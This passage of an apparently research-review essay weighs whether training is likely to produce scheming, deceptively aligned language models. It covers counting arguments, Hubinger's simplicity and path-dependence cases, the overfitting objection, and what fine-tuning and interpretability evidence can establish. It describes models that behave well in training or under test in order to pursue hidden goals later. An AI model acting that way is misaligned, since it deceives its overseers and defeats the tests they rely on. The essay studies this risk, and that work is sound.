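Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain part of the dependence on data. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether points are connected when the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between its points) is at most 3^L, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm, while those beyond it push the network towards guessing from the number of links at each point, a shortcut that Abbe and colleagues had also seen. Removing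 the graphs beyond the limit led ordinary transformers to learn the algorithm too. This limit can't fully explain the failures that Saparov and colleagues found, because their networks had enough layers for the path-merging algorithm.

### The counting argument

Even if training finds networks that search, it is unclear which objective they would pursue. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* describes a common form of reasoning about this, in which an X is the more likely result if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there's no strong reason to expect a Y.

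In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith applies this reasoning to scheming, where a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a scheming model to do well in training, so many unintended goals would produce the same low loss. A strict version of the argument assumes that all these goals are equally likely. A looser version assumes only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

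Hubinger's 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers two cases because researchers understand the biases of training poorly, and it doesn't rely on treating goals as equally likely. In one case, the result depends strongly on the path of training, including the order in which the network learns things. A network might first acquire a rough substitute for the intended goal, then learn enough about its training to see that good behaviour protects that substitute. From then on it would behave well for that reason, and training would do little to correct the goal.

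If the path of training matters little, training should find the simplest solution. Hubinger divides a model's complexity into its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its objective, and argues that candidate models differ mainly in their objective. A deceptive model can have any short objective, because it can work out how to behave from its knowledge of training. An aligned model has to store the intended objective or a reference to it. A summary of Hubinger's talk, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, adds that the deceptive model is slower because it has to do this extra reasoning.

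The claim that the deceptive model has a shorter description is doubtful. To do well in training, this model must also locate the training objective within its knowledge of the world, and it needs the reasoning that connects this objective to its own. Nobody has measured which model's description is longer.

### The comparison with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that networks will overfit badly, because far more of the functions that fit a training set fail on new examples than succeed. In practice, networks often generalise well, as in the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues. Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know no reason to prefer one.

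This is a convincing objection to the strict version, which gives no reason to count all goals equally. Defenders of other versions have several replies.

One reply is that the argument should count settings of the weights rather than functions. This avoids the false prediction, because simple functions can occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones. But the argument then needs an estimate of how much weight space each kind of objective occupies, which a list of possible goals doesn't provide.

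Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting because engineers spent years finding methods that prevent it, whereas nobody has found methods that prevent scheming. This reply has some merit, since architectures and starting weights are also design choices. But in experiments by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, plain SGD from an ordinary random start generalised well without augmentation, an L2 penalty or momentum.

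A more serious problem with Belrose and Pope's comparison to overfitting is that tests for overfitting use new examples from the same source as the training data. A scheming model would do well on those examples, because its goal would make it behave well whenever it seemed to be in training or under test. Good generalisation to ordinary test data therefore shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others, but not that it favours intended objectives over hidden ones. The comparison refutes a careless way of counting, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

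### What a count would have to measure

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden objectives for every intended one, and that each extra bit of description halves the volume of weight space a solution occupies. If every hidden objective needs 20 more bits than the intended one, together they occupy only about a thousandth as much volume. If each needs five fewer bits, they occupy 32,000 times as much. The 25-bit difference between these cases changes the relative volume by far more than the factor of 1,000 in the count. Real networks only roughly follow this rule, and nobody knows the number of bits for either kind of model.

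Tests of the volume hypothesis gave mixed results, so volume alone may not determine what training finds. Gradient descent must also be able to reach a hidden objective. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond the current task, knowledge of the training process, and reasoning that connects the two. If none of these parts lowers the loss without the others, gradient descent would have difficulty assembling them from random weights.

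That obstacle is smaller for language models. Training on text prediction can reward each part separately, since people write about goals, deception, and how developers train AI systems. Later training then only has to connect existing abilities. The combination would still have to lower the loss or increase the reward more than the alternatives do, and if the model had simply learned to do the task, there might be no error left for training to correct.

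Simplicity and speed can favour different solutions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. A list of every turn is quick to follow but takes many bits to store, while a general method for solving mazes is short but needs more computation. They expect pressure for short descriptions to favour search, and pressure for speed to favour ready-made rules. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so ordinary training doesn't penalise it for using all of them. But any layers it uses to compute how to appear aligned are unavailable for other work, which should matter most on tasks that need the network's full depth. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit on depth.

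### What evidence from trained models can show

Much of the 2025 and 2026 evidence about language models' aims comes from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that starts from trained weights. Such experiments can show that weights with a hidden objective exist and that a particular kind of further training reaches them. If researchers deliberately trained for that objective, its appearance is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it. To estimate that, researchers would need to train repeatedly on an ordinary objective from a stated starting model and count how many runs developed a hidden objective.

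We also can't infer from these experiments what training from random weights would find, because the starting weights can change the result completely. But starting from a pretrained model is realistic for predicting how deployed assistants behave, since developers also train them in stages. For that purpose, an argument about which solutions further training can reach from the pretrained weights is more relevant than one that counts solutions across all of weight space.

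Behaviour alone is weak evidence about a model's aims, because a hidden objective and the intended one could produce the same answers on every test. Internal evidence can separate them, but Sandmann and colleagues' chess results suggest that finding a representation is not enough. To establish that a model has a hidden objective, researchers would have to find where it represents the objective, change that representation, and check that the model's plans and actions change accordingly. Bush and colleagues did this for the routes in Sokoban, where they knew the rules and could guess in advance what a plan would look like.
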